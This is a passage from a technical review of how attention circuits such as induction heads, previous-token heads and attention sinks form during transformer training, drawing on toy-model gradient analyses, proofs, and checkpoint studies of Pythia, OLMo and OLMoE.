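The clamping results point to three interacting parts: the previous-token head, the matching of the current token with its earlier occurrence, and the copying of the label. Each learns more or less smoothly when the other two already work. Singh and colleagues explain the jump with a model in which the result depends on the product of three learned quantities. In its simplest form, with single numbers a, b and c and a target of 1, the loss is ½(1 − abc)², and gradient descent changes a at the rate

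da/dt = bc(1 − abc).

If all three numbers are 0.1, this rate is about 0.01. Clamping b and c at 1 raises it to 0.9, which is 90 times as fast. Without clamping, each part learns slowly at first because the other two are still weak, so the loss plateaus. As the parts grow, they speed one another up, and the loss then falls quickly even if none of them appears suddenly.

At checkpoints from ordinary training, label copying improved earlier than the rest of the circuit, which agrees with Bietti and colleagues. Both improvements looked sudden, and only clamping showed that the model learns copying smoothly when the correct attention is already there.

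Which part of the circuit forms most slowly depends on the data. More kinds of image delayed the matching, and more labels delayed the copying. Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary could therefore delay induction heads in language models. This might help explain why induction heads formed early in Hoogland and colleagues' small-vocabulary model, but that model differed from the others in too many ways to tell.

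The circuit was also redundant. All eight second-layer heads developed some induction-like attention, and accuracy stayed at about 98% whether Singh and colleagues removed the strongest head or the other seven. In separate runs with only one second-layer head active, each of the eight could learn the task, but the jump came later, so the extra heads made learning faster. The first layer had three previous-token heads, and an induction head could receive information from more than one of them.

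This setting leaves out most of what competes with induction in language. The sequences have only five items, the loss applies only to the last label, and there are no ordinary bigrams to learn.

### How context length affects the timing

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, prove the order for a case where all three parts of the circuit learn at the same time. Their model receives N pairs, each an item followed by a label, and must give the label for one of the items. It has two attention layers with one head each, no MLP layers, and a final linear layer. The layers place their outputs side by side instead of adding them, which keeps different kinds of information separate.

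If the items, labels and positions are vectors of length D, this model has 28D² weights, or 114,688 when D is 64. Muşat and colleagues prove that training changes these weights in only 19 independent ways, whatever the size of D. The proof assumes that all weights start at zero and that each update uses the gradient averaged over all possible data. It also assumes that the data has no preferred direction, so rotating all the item vectors, for instance, leaves their distribution unchanged. The gradient then has the same symmetry, which forces each block of weights into a fixed pattern that can only grow or shrink.

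Only three of the 19 numbers that describe these patterns became large in training. The first, α, makes each label attend to the item before it. The second, β, makes the final item attend to the label that carries its mark. The third, γ, copies that label to the output. When Muşat and colleagues trained only these three numbers, the induction head emerged in nearly the same way, but slightly faster.

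They count each number as having emerged when it reaches one half. If only these three can change, γ always emerges first, then β, then α, which is the order Bietti and colleagues found. The time γ takes is proportional to N, because the correct label makes up roughly 1/N of the average context. The signal for β has to pass through two such averages, one in each layer, so its initial gradient is proportional to 1/N² and the time it takes grows with N². Once β and γ are in place, α has a strong gradient and follows quickly.

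Doubling the context therefore roughly doubles the time until the output part is ready and quadruples the time until the whole induction head is. If these times were, say, 10 and 100 units with 10 pairs, they would become 20 and 400 with 20 pairs, and the gap between them would grow from 90 units to 380. The theorem gives only the rate of growth, so the factors are approximate, but the measured times did approach a quadratic curve. The factors apply to training time, not tokens. If every training step uses the same number of sequences, doubling their length doubles the tokens per step, so the whole head would need about eight times as many tokens.

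These factors don't carry over directly to a language model with a longer context window. Words in ordinary text often recur close together, and Muşat and colleagues suggest that this shortens the context that matters for learning. Their task also has only one prediction per sequence, while a language model learns from a prediction at every position. The proof of the order also assumes, among other simplifications, that all the vectors are at right angles to one another and that the question always concerns the last pair.

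Within the induction circuit, learning runs from the output backwards, but a larger mechanism that follows a chain of links starts with the simplest link. Muşat (2024), in *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, trained models to follow chains such as A to B, B to C and C to D. In a 24-layer model without MLP layers, an induction head for the first link formed after about 450 passes through the training data, and later heads reused it for the next links. This worked only when the training target included the intermediate answers. None of the 64 models that had to give only the final answer learned even a three-step chain.

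### Heads that compete and then separate

The redundancy that Singh and colleagues found raises the question of how similar heads come to have different functions. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion, 2026) studies this with a task in which each token depends on the previous 12. These 12 positions form three groups of four, and some groups affect the next token more than others. A single attention layer with three heads can solve the task, with each head attending to one group.

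The heads developed this division of work during training. At step 60, all three attended mainly to the most important group. By step 300, one had moved to the second group, and by step 1,000 each had its own group. Yüksel and colleagues call the first phase competitive and the second cooperative, because when one head leaves the shared pattern, the others adjust their contributions.

Separation depends on small initial differences between the heads. When Yüksel and colleagues gave the heads identical starting weights in a simplified model, the heads received the same updates and never separated, so the model learned only the first pattern. Larger differences in importance between the groups made the stages more distinct. When all the groups were equally important, the model learned one pattern first and then the other two together. With too little data, the model did not complete all the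 stages.

At each stage, the model learned where to attend and how to use the copied information at the same time. In the induction tasks, however, copying began before the attention was useful. The two results are compatible because each head's pattern here depends only on position and improves the predictions without help from another layer.

Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, found a similar sequence in a model they could analyse mathematically. Its heads have to find one token with a hidden signal among others that contain only noise. All the heads first align with the average direction of the signal, and only later with the directions in which it varies. For vectors of length D, the first phase takes on the order of D training examples and the second on the order of D log D. When D was 10,000, the heads began to align after about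 1 unit of training time and to separate after about 10. The time of separation varied between runs because it depended on the random starting weights.

When a head counts as specialised therefore depends on whether the term means that its attention is organised or that it has a function other heads don't share. In Yüksel and colleagues' example, the last head to separate met the first definition at step 60 and the second at step 1,000. Both tasks use only one attention layer, so neither can show how competition between heads affects the formation of an induction circuit.

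## Attention heads in three models of about one billion parameters

Large language models are too expensive to retrain with one part of a circuit clamped, so researchers use checkpoints from the original run to work out when attention heads form. Xu did this for Pythia 1B, which has 128 attention heads, and for OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which have 256 each. OLMoE has seven billion parameters but uses about one billion for each token. The work is a single-author preprint with one training run per model, and some of its figures conflict.

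### What the thresholds mean

The scores come from the A B … A test described earlier, with sequences of 256 tokens. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, a companion paper on the method, defines selectivity as

attention on the target ÷ 1/(T − k),

where T is the number of tokens in the context and k is the number of target positions. An even spread over 256 tokens gives each about 0.4% of the attention. The induction threshold of 50 would then require about 20% of a head's attention, and the previous-token threshold of 100 about 39%.

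This formula can't produce a score above 255, but one previous-token head in Pythia 1B scores 98 million. The denominator was probably each head's measured average attention to the other positions, which approaches zero as the head concentrates on its target. If so, the thresholds correspond to about 16% and 28% of the head's attention, and a head can qualify while most of its attention goes elsewhere. Scores of ten thousand and one million would both mean that a head attends almost entirely to its target.

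### When induction heads appear

For Pythia 1B, Xu lists checkpoints at steps 1, 8, 64, 256, 512, 3,000, 10,000, 38,000 and 143,000. Xu gives token counts of 8.4 million for step 8 and 67 million for step 64, but Pythia's batch size implies twice as many, 16.8 million and 134 million. The error doesn't affect the dates below, because the heads formed later.

A checkpoint shows only that a change happened since the previous one, so the table gives both ends of each interval, in billions of tokens:

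| Milestone | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 heads with an induction score of at least 50 | 1.1–6.3 | 10–23 | by 20 |
| 30 heads with a previous-token score of at least 30 | 1.1–6.3 | 52–117 | by 20 |
| 10% of heads are attention sinks | 1.1–6.3 | 117–264 | 20–41 |
| 50% of heads are attention sinks | 80–300 | 117–264 | 104–419 |

Xu concludes that induction and previous-token heads form within the first 0.3 to 2.1% of training. Pythia has the highest percentage only because its run was the shortest. Measured in tokens, its induction heads form the earliest of the three models.

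The figure of 23 billion tokens for OLMo is when its third induction head forms. Xu puts the first at 10 billion in one place, but elsewhere counts one of the final model's induction heads as present at 2 billion and two at 10 billion. OLMo's first public checkpoint is at 2 billion tokens, so the first head may have formed before then. For Pythia, Xu also counts one of the final model's induction heads as present at 0.5 billion tokens, but in the analysis of individual heads, none exceeds the threshold before 6.3 billion.

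More frequent checkpoints would settle some of this. According to Ai2's *Model Card for OLMo 2 1B Early Training Checkpoints*, OLMo 1B's successor has them for the early part of its run. (Ai2 is the Allen Institute for AI.)

### Previous-token heads

These checkpoints are too far apart to show whether previous-token or induction heads formed first. In Pythia, both milestones fall between consecutive checkpoints at steps 512 and 3,000, and in OLMoE both kinds of head are already present at the first checkpoint. OLMo reaches the induction milestone at 23 billion tokens and the previous-token milestone at 117 billion, but these dates don't establish the order because the induction milestone requires three heads and the previous-token milestone requires thirty. OLMo finishes training with only nine heads above the stricter previous-token threshold of 100, so the later date shows when weaker previous-token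 attention became common.

Xu also studied a 124-million-parameter model with 89 checkpoints, about 200 steps apart. The earliest induction heads and previous-token heads, classified by what they were at the end of training, both reached a participation ratio of 15 at step 800. All five induction heads had reached it by step 1,000, but the last of the nine previous-token heads didn't reach it until step 4,600. The heads' attention patterns may have formed at a different time.

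The finished models need their previous-token heads for induction. When Xu removed the eight or nine strongest, accuracy on the induction test fell from 4.05% to zero in Pythia 1B, from 1% to zero in OLMo and from 4.8% to 0.3% in OLMoE. The comparison with removing random heads is doubtful, because Xu reports exactly the same control results for this experiment as for the removal of three or four induction heads, which are mostly in different layers from the previous-token heads. However, the experiments on artificial tasks showed that an induction head can start learning before the previous-token head it will depend on has formed.

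### Most heads become attention sinks much later

Xu classes a head as an attention sink if its score for the first token is at least 30 and higher than its scores for the other patterns. OLMo had almost no sinks after 52 billion training tokens, but they made up 7% of its heads at 117 billion and 70% at 264 billion, then levelled off at 81%. In OLMoE, the share rose from 3.5% at 20 billion tokens to 42% at 104 billion and 76% at the end of training. In Pythia, it rose from 11% at 6.3 billion tokens to 58% at the end.

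Xu calculates that OLMo took 11.5 times as many training tokens for sinks to reach half of all heads as it took to reach the induction milestone. For OLMoE, the ratio was 21. These ratios are uncertain because of the gaps between checkpoints. The true ratio could be anywhere from about 5 to 26 for OLMo and is at least 5 for OLMoE, so the two changes are well apart even at the lower figures. This affects any claim about when attention heads form, because counting all heads with a strong attention pattern would place the formation of most of OLMo's heads between 117 and 264 billion tokens, long after its first induction heads.

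The first two layers had no sinks at any checkpoint in any of the three models. Sinks appeared first in the middle layers and spread from there. Xu suggests that this pattern is not useful in a head until earlier layers have combined information from several positions, but did not test the idea.

Xu also attributes the sudden rise in OLMo and the gradual one in OLMoE to their different architectures, arguing that both models were trained on the same dataset, DCLM. However, *Model Card for OLMo 1B July 2024* (2024) lists OLMo's training data as an improved version of a different dataset, Dolma, so the data could also explain the difference. The rise in OLMo may also have been less sudden than it looks, because the checkpoints on either side of it are 147 billion tokens apart.

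### Heads that lose the induction pattern

The models can perform induction from early in training, but the heads that perform it change. Xu compared the induction heads at the first checkpoint that had any with those at the end of training, using the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. Pythia 1B had five induction heads at 6.3 billion tokens and three at the end. Two heads were in both sets, so the index is 2/6, or 0.33. The index was 0.33 for OLMo and 0.29 for OLMoE. With thresholds from 30 to 100, it stayed between 0.2 and 0.5.

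In OLMo, the overlap is low because more heads became induction heads later, and none of the earliest ones dropped out. In OLMoE, the two strongest induction heads at 20 billion tokens had scores of 165 and 156 but finished at 3 and 1. Sink heads were much more stable, and none stopped being a sink.

A head can lose the induction pattern and still help with induction, so Xu tested the effect of removing such heads. The table gives the change in accuracy on the induction test, in percentage points:

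| Heads removed | Attention at the end of training | When induction heads first appear | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B: three heads that lost the pattern | First token | −10.2 | +0.3 |
| OLMoE: all heads that lost the pattern | Mixed | −10.3 | −4.0 |
| OLMoE: one of these heads | Earlier copy of the current token | Not given | −3.1 |
| OLMoE: another of these heads | First token | Not given | −0.3 |

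The heads that became sinks had stopped contributing, but the OLMoE head that came to attend to earlier copies of the current token still contributed. This fits with the other OLMoE head described earlier, which attended to earlier copies throughout training and also contributed to induction. Xu treats finding the earlier copy as a step in the induction circuit. The basic two-head circuit has no separate head for this step, so OLMoE may use an additional route, but Xu didn't trace how these heads affect later ones.

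The low accuracy of the finished models makes such tests noisy. Pythia and OLMoE both score below 5% at the end of training, though they must have scored above 10% when their induction heads first appeared, since removing those heads lowered their accuracy by more than 10 points. Removing random heads can also have large effects. When Xu removed eight random sets of heads from Pythia 1B, accuracy ranged from 0.65% to 28%, compared with 4.05% for the intact model. The turnover experiments use four to eight random sets as controls, which is better than one but still few. A change of 0.3 points is too small to distinguish from no effect.

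There is better evidence that the heads found with random tokens also matter in real text. Removing OLMoE's four induction heads damaged its predictions of repeated tokens in web text far more than removing random heads from the same layers did. But chance probably determines which heads take on the function. Xu trained six 51-million-parameter models on the same retrieval task with different random seeds. One relied on heads in the first layer, while the other five used heads in the last three layers.

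A head's attention pattern also does not reliably show what the head does on more complicated tasks. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, applied the same procedure to four such tasks, including completing a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. The procedure worked in all three models, but the circuit it found in one did not carry over to the others.

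### Induction heads that become function-vector heads

A head that looks like a sink on random tokens might do something useful on text that contains a task. For example, a test with random tokens would not show what function-vector heads do, which is to carry a representation of the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate, such as giving the opposite of a word.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, identified these heads by their effect on the prediction. They averaged a head's output over many prompts for one task, then substituted that average for the head's output on a prompt whose examples had shuffled answers. The head's function-vector score is how much this raised the probability of the correct answer. They calculated the scores from 37 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt.

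They then followed the top 2% of heads by each score through eight checkpoints of seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 (2.1 billion tokens), and their scores rose sharply before levelling off. Function-vector heads appeared at about step 16,000 (34 billion tokens) and strengthened gradually until the end of training.

Many of the heads that became function-vector heads started with induction scores as high as those of the heads that remained induction heads. Their induction scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no heads that changed in the other direction, since those that finished as induction heads had low function-vector scores at every checkpoint they examined.

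Yin and Steinhardt offer two explanations. The first is that induction is a simpler early version of the function-vector mechanism, which later replaces it. This doesn't account for the function-vector heads that never had high induction scores. The second is that the heads whose induction scores fall still perform induction, but divide their attention between it and other functions. If so, function-vector heads that don't perform induction should matter less, but removing them still does serious damage. They lean towards the first explanation, although they did not test whether function-vector heads still form without induction heads.

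The two kinds of head also affect different measures of in-context learning. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads with low function-vector scores reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads. In models above 345 million parameters, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads for Olsson and colleagues' measure, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. However, few-shot accuracy began to improve at about step 1,000, when the induction heads appeared and function-vector scores were still low. Induction heads may therefore help with few-shot tasks early in training, even if they contribute little in the finished model.

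### What determines when induction heads form

Yin and Steinhardt found similar formation times in Pythia models of very different sizes. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) reports the same for several other kinds of specialised head in the Pythia family. All Pythia models use the same batch size (the number of sequences per training step) and context length, so comparing them can't show whether either affects when heads form.

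Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, varied both. They trained small models with MLP layers on one billion tokens of web text and recorded the strongest prefix-matching score at each of 30 checkpoints. To date the heads, they fitted three connected straight lines to the curve and took the first bend, where the score starts to rise. Across 35 models, including six from the Pythia family, the number of training steps before this point was approximately

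U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62),

where B is the batch size and C is the context length in tokens. Each step processes B × C tokens, so the number of tokens is

N = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38.

When the batch size doubles, induction heads therefore form after about 23% fewer steps but about 55% more tokens. When the context length doubles, they form after 35% fewer steps but 30% more tokens, a much smaller delay than the roughly eightfold one implied by Muşat and colleagues' proof for an artificial task. In ordinary text, a longer context contains more repeated pairs and gives the model more predictions to learn from at each step. Aoyama and colleagues think these benefits outweigh the greater difficulty of finding the right token.

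Model size had no significant effect on when the heads formed. The formula fits well, with a correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed token counts, but all six Pythia models share one setting, so the fit for very large batches depends on that setting alone. Aoyama and colleagues dated only attention heads. If batch size affects MLP features differently, two runs of the same model with different batch sizes could form heads and features in different orders.

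For Pythia, the formula gives about step 390, or 0.8 billion tokens. This is compatible with Xu's finding of a head with an induction score of 125 at 2.1 billion tokens, because the formula estimates when the rise begins. OLMo 1B processes about 2.1 million tokens per step in sequences of 4,096 tokens, so the formula gives about 0.7 billion tokens. The formula was not fitted to OLMo models, but Aoyama and colleagues also expect induction heads to form before the first public OLMo checkpoint. So 10 or 23 billion tokens seems late for OLMo's first induction head, though not for additional ones.

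The training text had a different effect. When Aoyama and colleagues kept batch size and context length fixed but increased the share of passages with repeated bigrams, the induction scores rose faster and ended higher, with no significant change in when the rise began. To find out how much repetition the heads need, they generated text from natural bigram statistics and controlled two quantities:

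- **Frequency** is the share of tokens that repeat an earlier A after the sequence A B.
- **Reliability** is how often B then follows again.

Reliability mattered more than frequency. When reliability was 10%, induction heads never formed, however frequent the repetitions were. The fitted boundary for heads to form is a reliability of about 37% when the frequency is 10%, and about 89% when the frequency is 1%.

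In fully artificial text, where each token was independent of the one before except for the imposed repetitions, no head developed the induction attention pattern. This was true even with the frequency and reliability of repetition both at 90%, although other measures showed some induction-like behaviour. When the text also had bigram statistics to learn, induction heads formed at this level of repetition. Learning bigrams may therefore help induction heads to form, but this experiment can't show whether the model learned them in its MLP layers, its heads or the direct path.

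## What gradient calculations predict about the order

Aoyama and colleagues' formula estimates when induction heads start to form, but it doesn't explain why a head takes so long to attend to anything in particular. The gradient explains part of this delay. In a model simple enough to work through by hand, the weights that set where a head attends get almost no training signal at first, while the weights that set what it copies can get a strong one.

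### Why query-key weights start slowly

Take a one-layer model with one attention head and no MLP layer. Let V be the head's value and output weights combined (W_O W_V in the earlier formula), and let U be the matrix that turns the residual stream into a prediction. The error at position i is a vector eᵢ, which has 1 for the correct next token and 0 for all others, minus the probabilities the model gave. One step of gradient descent changes V in proportion to

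Σᵢ Uᵀeᵢ (Σⱼ Aᵢⱼxⱼ)ᵀ.

The head reads the sum in brackets. An untrained head spreads its attention almost evenly, so this sum is roughly the average of the context, which isn't close to zero. V can therefore learn from the first step, as long as U isn't close to zero either.

The query-key weights affect the prediction only through the attention scores. Let bᵢⱼ = eᵢᵀUVxⱼ, which measures how much copying from position j would improve the prediction at position i. Gradient descent pushes the score for position j up in proportion to

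Aᵢⱼ(bᵢⱼ − b̄ᵢ),

where b̄ᵢ is the average of bᵢⱼ over all positions, weighted by attention. A position gains attention only if copying from it helps more than average. When V is near zero, the head copies almost nothing from any position, so changing where it attends barely changes the output and the scores get almost no signal.

There is a second cause of delay, because each score is the product of a query and a key. The updates to the two matrices are proportional to

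- Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ(bᵢⱼ − b̄ᵢ) W_K xⱼxᵢᵀ for the query weights W_Q, and
- Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ(bᵢⱼ − b̄ᵢ) W_Q xᵢxⱼᵀ for the key weights W_K.

The update to W_Q contains W_K as a factor, and vice versa, so both matrices change slowly when both are near zero and never change if both are exactly zero. When V, W_Q and W_K have typical size ε, the updates to W_Q and W_K are of order ε², while the update to V doesn't shrink with ε.

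An invented example with single numbers shows how long the delay can be. A head reads two positions, one with the number it should output and one with unrelated noise of the same average size. It gives the useful position a share a = 1/(1 + e^(−qk)) of its attention and multiplies what it reads by v. The average loss is

½[(1 − va)² + v²(1 − a)²].

While a is close to one half, v grows at the rate ½(1 − v) and q at the rate ¼vk. If all three numbers start at 0.01, v initially grows about 20,000 times as fast as q. v reaches 0.5 after about 1.4 units of training time, but attention to the useful position takes about 19 units to reach 60%. If all three start at 0.3, these times are about 0.7 and 4.4, so the delay depends heavily on the initial scale. In both cases, v alone can halve the loss before the attention changes much.

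What a head copies can therefore change long before an attention score shows that the head has formed. This might help explain why the participation ratio of Xu's strongest induction head rose before its induction score did, but Xu didn't measure the head's weights separately.

### Two stages that depend on the settings

*How Do Transformers Learn Topic Structure* (Li, Li and Risteski, 2023) reports this delay in a one-layer model without an MLP layer, trained to fill in hidden words in artificial documents. The vocabulary had ten topics of ten words each, and most documents drew on two to four topics. All the weight matrices started near zero and trained at the same time. During the first 400 steps, the value matrix grew while the query and key matrices stayed close to zero. From step 400 to step 1,000, the query and key matrices grew and the size of the value matrix levelled off.

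The value matrix learned which words share a topic. Each visible word raised the probability of other words from its topic, which was useful even with attention spread evenly over the document. When Li and colleagues kept attention even throughout and trained only the value matrix, the final loss was only slightly higher than when they trained everything. Training the query-key weights therefore added little in this task, though it did make words attend more to others from the same topic.

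The same information can also be stored outside the head. Li and colleagues proved that if attention stays uniform and only the token embeddings are trained, the best embeddings are more similar for words that share a topic. So, as with bigrams, the component that learned this information can't be identified from the model's predictions alone.

A four-layer transformer trained on Wikipedia roughly followed the two stages. Its query and key matrices stayed near zero for about the first 100 steps, then grew over the next 300. The stages are sensitive to the initial scale and the learning rate, and Li and colleagues note that they usually aren't visible with common default hyperparameters. To simplify the second stage, their theory freezes the value matrix, but in the actual runs this matrix kept rotating after its size levelled off.

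The optimiser could also shrink the delay. Language models usually train with Adam, which divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradient. In the example with v, q and k, Adam would move all three numbers by similar amounts per step, although their gradients differ 20,000-fold, and most of the delay would disappear. Some delay may remain, because real gradients are noisy and Adam can't recover a signal that the noise hides. The gradient argument is therefore much better evidence about plain gradient descent from small initial weights than about Pythia or OLMo.

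### The first steps in an attention-only model

*How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) calculates how large each set of weights becomes in the first steps of training on natural text. The model can have several layers, each with one attention head and no MLP. A single matrix in each layer replaces the separate query and key weights. The paper's "output matrix" is U from above, which turns the residual stream into a prediction and is not part of a head.

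If all weights start at zero, they begin to change one after another:

1. **Step 1.** Only the output matrix changes. The value matrix has no gradient yet, because nothing it adds to the residual stream would reach the prediction.
2. **Step 2.** The value matrix starts to change. Its gradient contains the output matrix, which has a size proportional to the learning rate η, so the change is proportional to η².
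3. **Step 3.** The query-key matrix starts to change. Its gradient contains both the output matrix, now about 2η, and the value matrix, about η². Multiplying these by each other and by the learning rate gives 2η⁴.

The output matrix first learns bigram statistics. Its leading term is sηB̄ after s steps, where the entry of B̄ for tokens i and j is

P(i)P(j | i) − P(i)/|V|.

P(i) is the share of the text made up by token i, P(j | i) is how often token j follows i, and |V| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. If i makes up 1% of the text and j follows it 20% of the time, the entry for the pair is about 0.002. The model can learn these bigrams through the direct path, without an attention head or an MLP layer.

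The value matrix combines the bigram statistics with a record of which tokens tend to appear anywhere before a given token. In the children's stories Im and colleagues used, "pond" and "lake" often come before "fish". The query-key matrix starts to give more attention to tokens that help predict the next token.

The main theorem also covers small random starting weights. For each matrix, it gives a leading term and a limit on how far the actual weights can be from that term. The leading term is a coefficient times a matrix of text statistics. The table gives the values for 10 steps at a learning rate of 0.001. C(s,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from s, and T is the length of the training sequences in tokens.

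| Weights | Leading coefficient after s steps | Value at s = 10, η = 0.001 | Limit on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output matrix | sη | 0.01 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Value matrix | C(s,2)η² | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Query-key matrix | (3C(s,4) + 2C(s,3))η⁴ | 8.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ × T |

The coefficient for the value matrix is about 50,000 times the one for the query-key matrix. For the query-key matrix, though, the possible error is larger than the leading term. The theorem requires η to be at least 1/T, so T must be at least 1,000 here, and the limit on the error is then at least 1.3 × 10⁻⁶, about 1,500 times the coefficient. The matrix of text statistics is too small to make up the difference, because the other limits in the proof imply that its norm, a measure of its overall size, is at most 2. The possible error also exceeds the leading term at every other number of steps the theorem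 covers.

The theorem therefore proves that the query-key weights stay very small, but not that they follow the predicted pattern. For the other two matrices, the leading term exceeds the possible error only if the text's statistics form a matrix with a large enough norm, above 0.03 for the output matrix and about 0.27 for the value matrix. The calculation that starts from zero is more reliable evidence for the order, because in that calculation the query-key matrix doesn't change until the third step.

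The theorem covers a very short part of training, at most 19 steps with sequences of 1,000 tokens and a learning rate of 0.001. It also assumes plain gradient descent on the whole dataset at every step. But merging the query and key weights removes one of the two causes of their slow start, so they would start even more slowly as separate matrices near zero.

### Tests on a small model and on Pythia

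Im and colleagues tested the predictions on a three-layer attention-only model with a 3,000-word vocabulary, trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They compared the directions of the learned and predicted weights using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same. At a learning rate of 0.005, the similarity stayed at or above 0.998 for every set of weights during 100 passes through the data, or 3,200 steps. The theorem covers only the first five steps at this learning rate. So the predicted pattern for the query-key weights was accurate in this model, even though the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

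With a learning rate ten times higher, the model learned more and moved further from the predictions, but all similarities were still above 0.7 after 100 passes. By then the loss had fallen to 5.35 from 8.00, the value for guessing evenly among 3,000 words.

Cosine similarity ignores the size of the weights, so it can't show which of them mattered most. For that, Im and colleagues removed the predicted component from one matrix at a time and measured the loss again:

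| Component removed | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 5.349 |
| Query-key matrix, one layer | 5.350 to 5.361 |
| Value matrix, one layer | 6.192 to 6.526 |
| Output matrix | 8.287 |

After more than 3,000 steps, the model barely used what its query-key weights had learned in the predicted direction, while the value matrix in every layer was already important. This is the most direct evidence for the order of learning on text, because the test measures the effect on predictions. But the model still performed poorly, and the test doesn't show what would happen with Adam or MLP layers.

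Im and colleagues tested the predictions on checkpoints of Pythia 1.4B, an ordinary language model. They used 100,000 samples of web text to calculate the predicted relations between tokens, then compared these with the relations in the model's query-key weights and in each layer's output. Early in training, the outputs matched the predictions closely in all layers, and the query-key weights did so in all but the first. The match weakened later, starting in the earlier layers. The comparison of outputs gave very similar results on a second dataset.

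Im and colleagues compared individual heads in layers 2, 13 and 24. The heads in layer 2 were slow to reach the predicted pattern. Those in layer 13 diverged from one another fastest, which Im and colleagues interpret as specialisation starting in the middle layers. Three layers are too few to find where specialisation starts, and a head can move away from the common pattern without acquiring a useful function. Xu found that attention sinks also appeared first in the middle layers of other models, but nobody has tested whether this is the same change.

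The Pythia comparison also includes some early evidence about MLP layers. When Im and colleagues left out a layer's MLP output, the match between the outputs and the predictions stayed much the same, except in the first layer. They suggest that MLP layers may initially act like the value matrix in their theory, with the first one creating associations between tokens that later layers keep. But they gave the model only one token at a time, so every head had to attend to that token, and the test can't detect what heads contribute by moving information between positions.

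### A task where the layer after attention learns first

Two proofs about models with a trained linear layer after the attention reach opposite conclusions about which part is ready first. Unlike a real MLP layer, this layer has no nonlinear function.

In *Training Dynamics of Transformers to Recognize Word Co-occurrence via Gradient Flow Analysis*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied a model that must report whether two target words both appear in a text. Half of the texts contain both words, and the rest are split equally between texts with only the first, only the second, and neither. Every text also contains one common word, similar to "the". The model has a single attention layer with separate query, key and value matrices, followed by what Yang and colleagues call a linear MLP layer.

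This model can classify every text correctly while its attention is still even. Its output is then roughly the sum of a learned score for each word. Suppose each target word scores 2, the common word scores −3, and all other words score about 0. A text with both targets gets 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, a text with one target gets −1, and a text with neither gets −3. The sign is right in each case, so the model doesn't need the words' positions.

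Yang and colleagues prove that training produces such scores in a short first phase, while the attention stays close to its starting values. The target words gain positive scores first because they appear more often in texts with the answer "yes". For a while, this makes the model worse on texts with only one target. The errors on those texts then give the common word a negative score. By the end of the phase, the model classifies every training example correctly, but only by a small margin, so the loss is still high. In the second phase, the attention and the linear layer change together. The two target words attend more to each other and less to the common word, and the loss falls almost to zero.

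The initial scale helps the linear layer learn first. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the attention matrices start with a typical size of about 1/√(Lm) and the linear layer with about 1/√m₁, where L is the number of words in the text, m is the dimension of the queries, keys and values, and m₁ is the number of neurons in the linear layer. For L = 100, m = 10,000 and m₁ = 100, these sizes are 0.001 and 0.1. Because the queries and keys start very small, the attention is spread almost evenly over the words and gets little signal.

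Describing this as an MLP layer learning before the attention layer is slightly misleading, because a word's score depends on the product of the linear layer's weights and the value matrix, which is part of the attention layer. By the end of the first phase, the scores are growing mainly because the value matrix is changing. The proof therefore shows that the query-key weights learn late, but not that an MLP layer learns before the rest of the head.

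### A task where attention settles first

*How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (Huang, Liang and Yang, 2025) studies a task that a model can't solve if it spreads its attention evenly over the input. The input is a string of the letters a and b, and the model must report whether the total number of "ab" and "ba" pairs in it is even. The total is even exactly when the first and last letters match. For example, "aabba" contains one "ab" and one "ba", which makes an even total, and it starts and ends with "a".

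No linear layer can solve the task until the attention depends on the letters. With even attention, the model would again have to add up one score per letter and position. The strings "aa" and "bb" would need positive totals, and "ab" and "ba" negative ones. But the two pairs contain the same letters in the same positions overall, so they must have the same combined total, which can't be both positive and negative.

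The model has one attention layer, with the query and key weights merged into a single matrix, and a linear layer that gives each letter and position a score. All weights start at zero, and training takes place in two phases:

1. **The attention acquires a preference.** Strings with only one letter always have the answer "yes", so the linear layer first learns a positive score for the first position. The last letter then starts to attend more to the first letter when the two match and less when they differ. In strings where they differ, the attention moves to the other positions, especially the second, and the linear layer gives these negative scores.
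2. **The linear layer widens the margin.** A suitable linear layer could now separate the "yes" strings from the "no" strings. The attention hardly changes any more, while the linear layer turns towards the solution with the widest margin and its weights keep growing in proportion to the logarithm of training time.

The attention settles first in this proof, although it doesn't start first. After t steps, the first position's score is of order ηt, while the proven minimum for the difference in attention scores is of order η²t². If ηt is 0.1, these are roughly 0.1 and 0.01, ignoring constants. The attention also needn't become sharp, since the theorem guarantees only that the model gives the first or second position more than an even share of attention at the end of the first phase.

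Huang and colleagues also trained the model on a related task, working out one step at a time whether a string has an even number of b's. When they trained it only on these steps, the gradient vanished at the start. The answer at each step again depends on whether two letters match, so when attention is spread evenly, every letter appears equally often with both answers and the linear layer gets no gradient. Without a trained linear layer, the attention gets no gradient either. Adding shorter strings from the first task, including those with only one letter, solved the problem.

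### Assumptions behind the opposite orders

The proofs differ in the task, the initial scale and the step size, and neither varies these one at a time:

| | Yang and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Can even attention solve the task? | Yes | No |
| Starting weights | Random, with the linear layer's larger than the attention's | All zero |
| Query and key weights | Separate | Merged |
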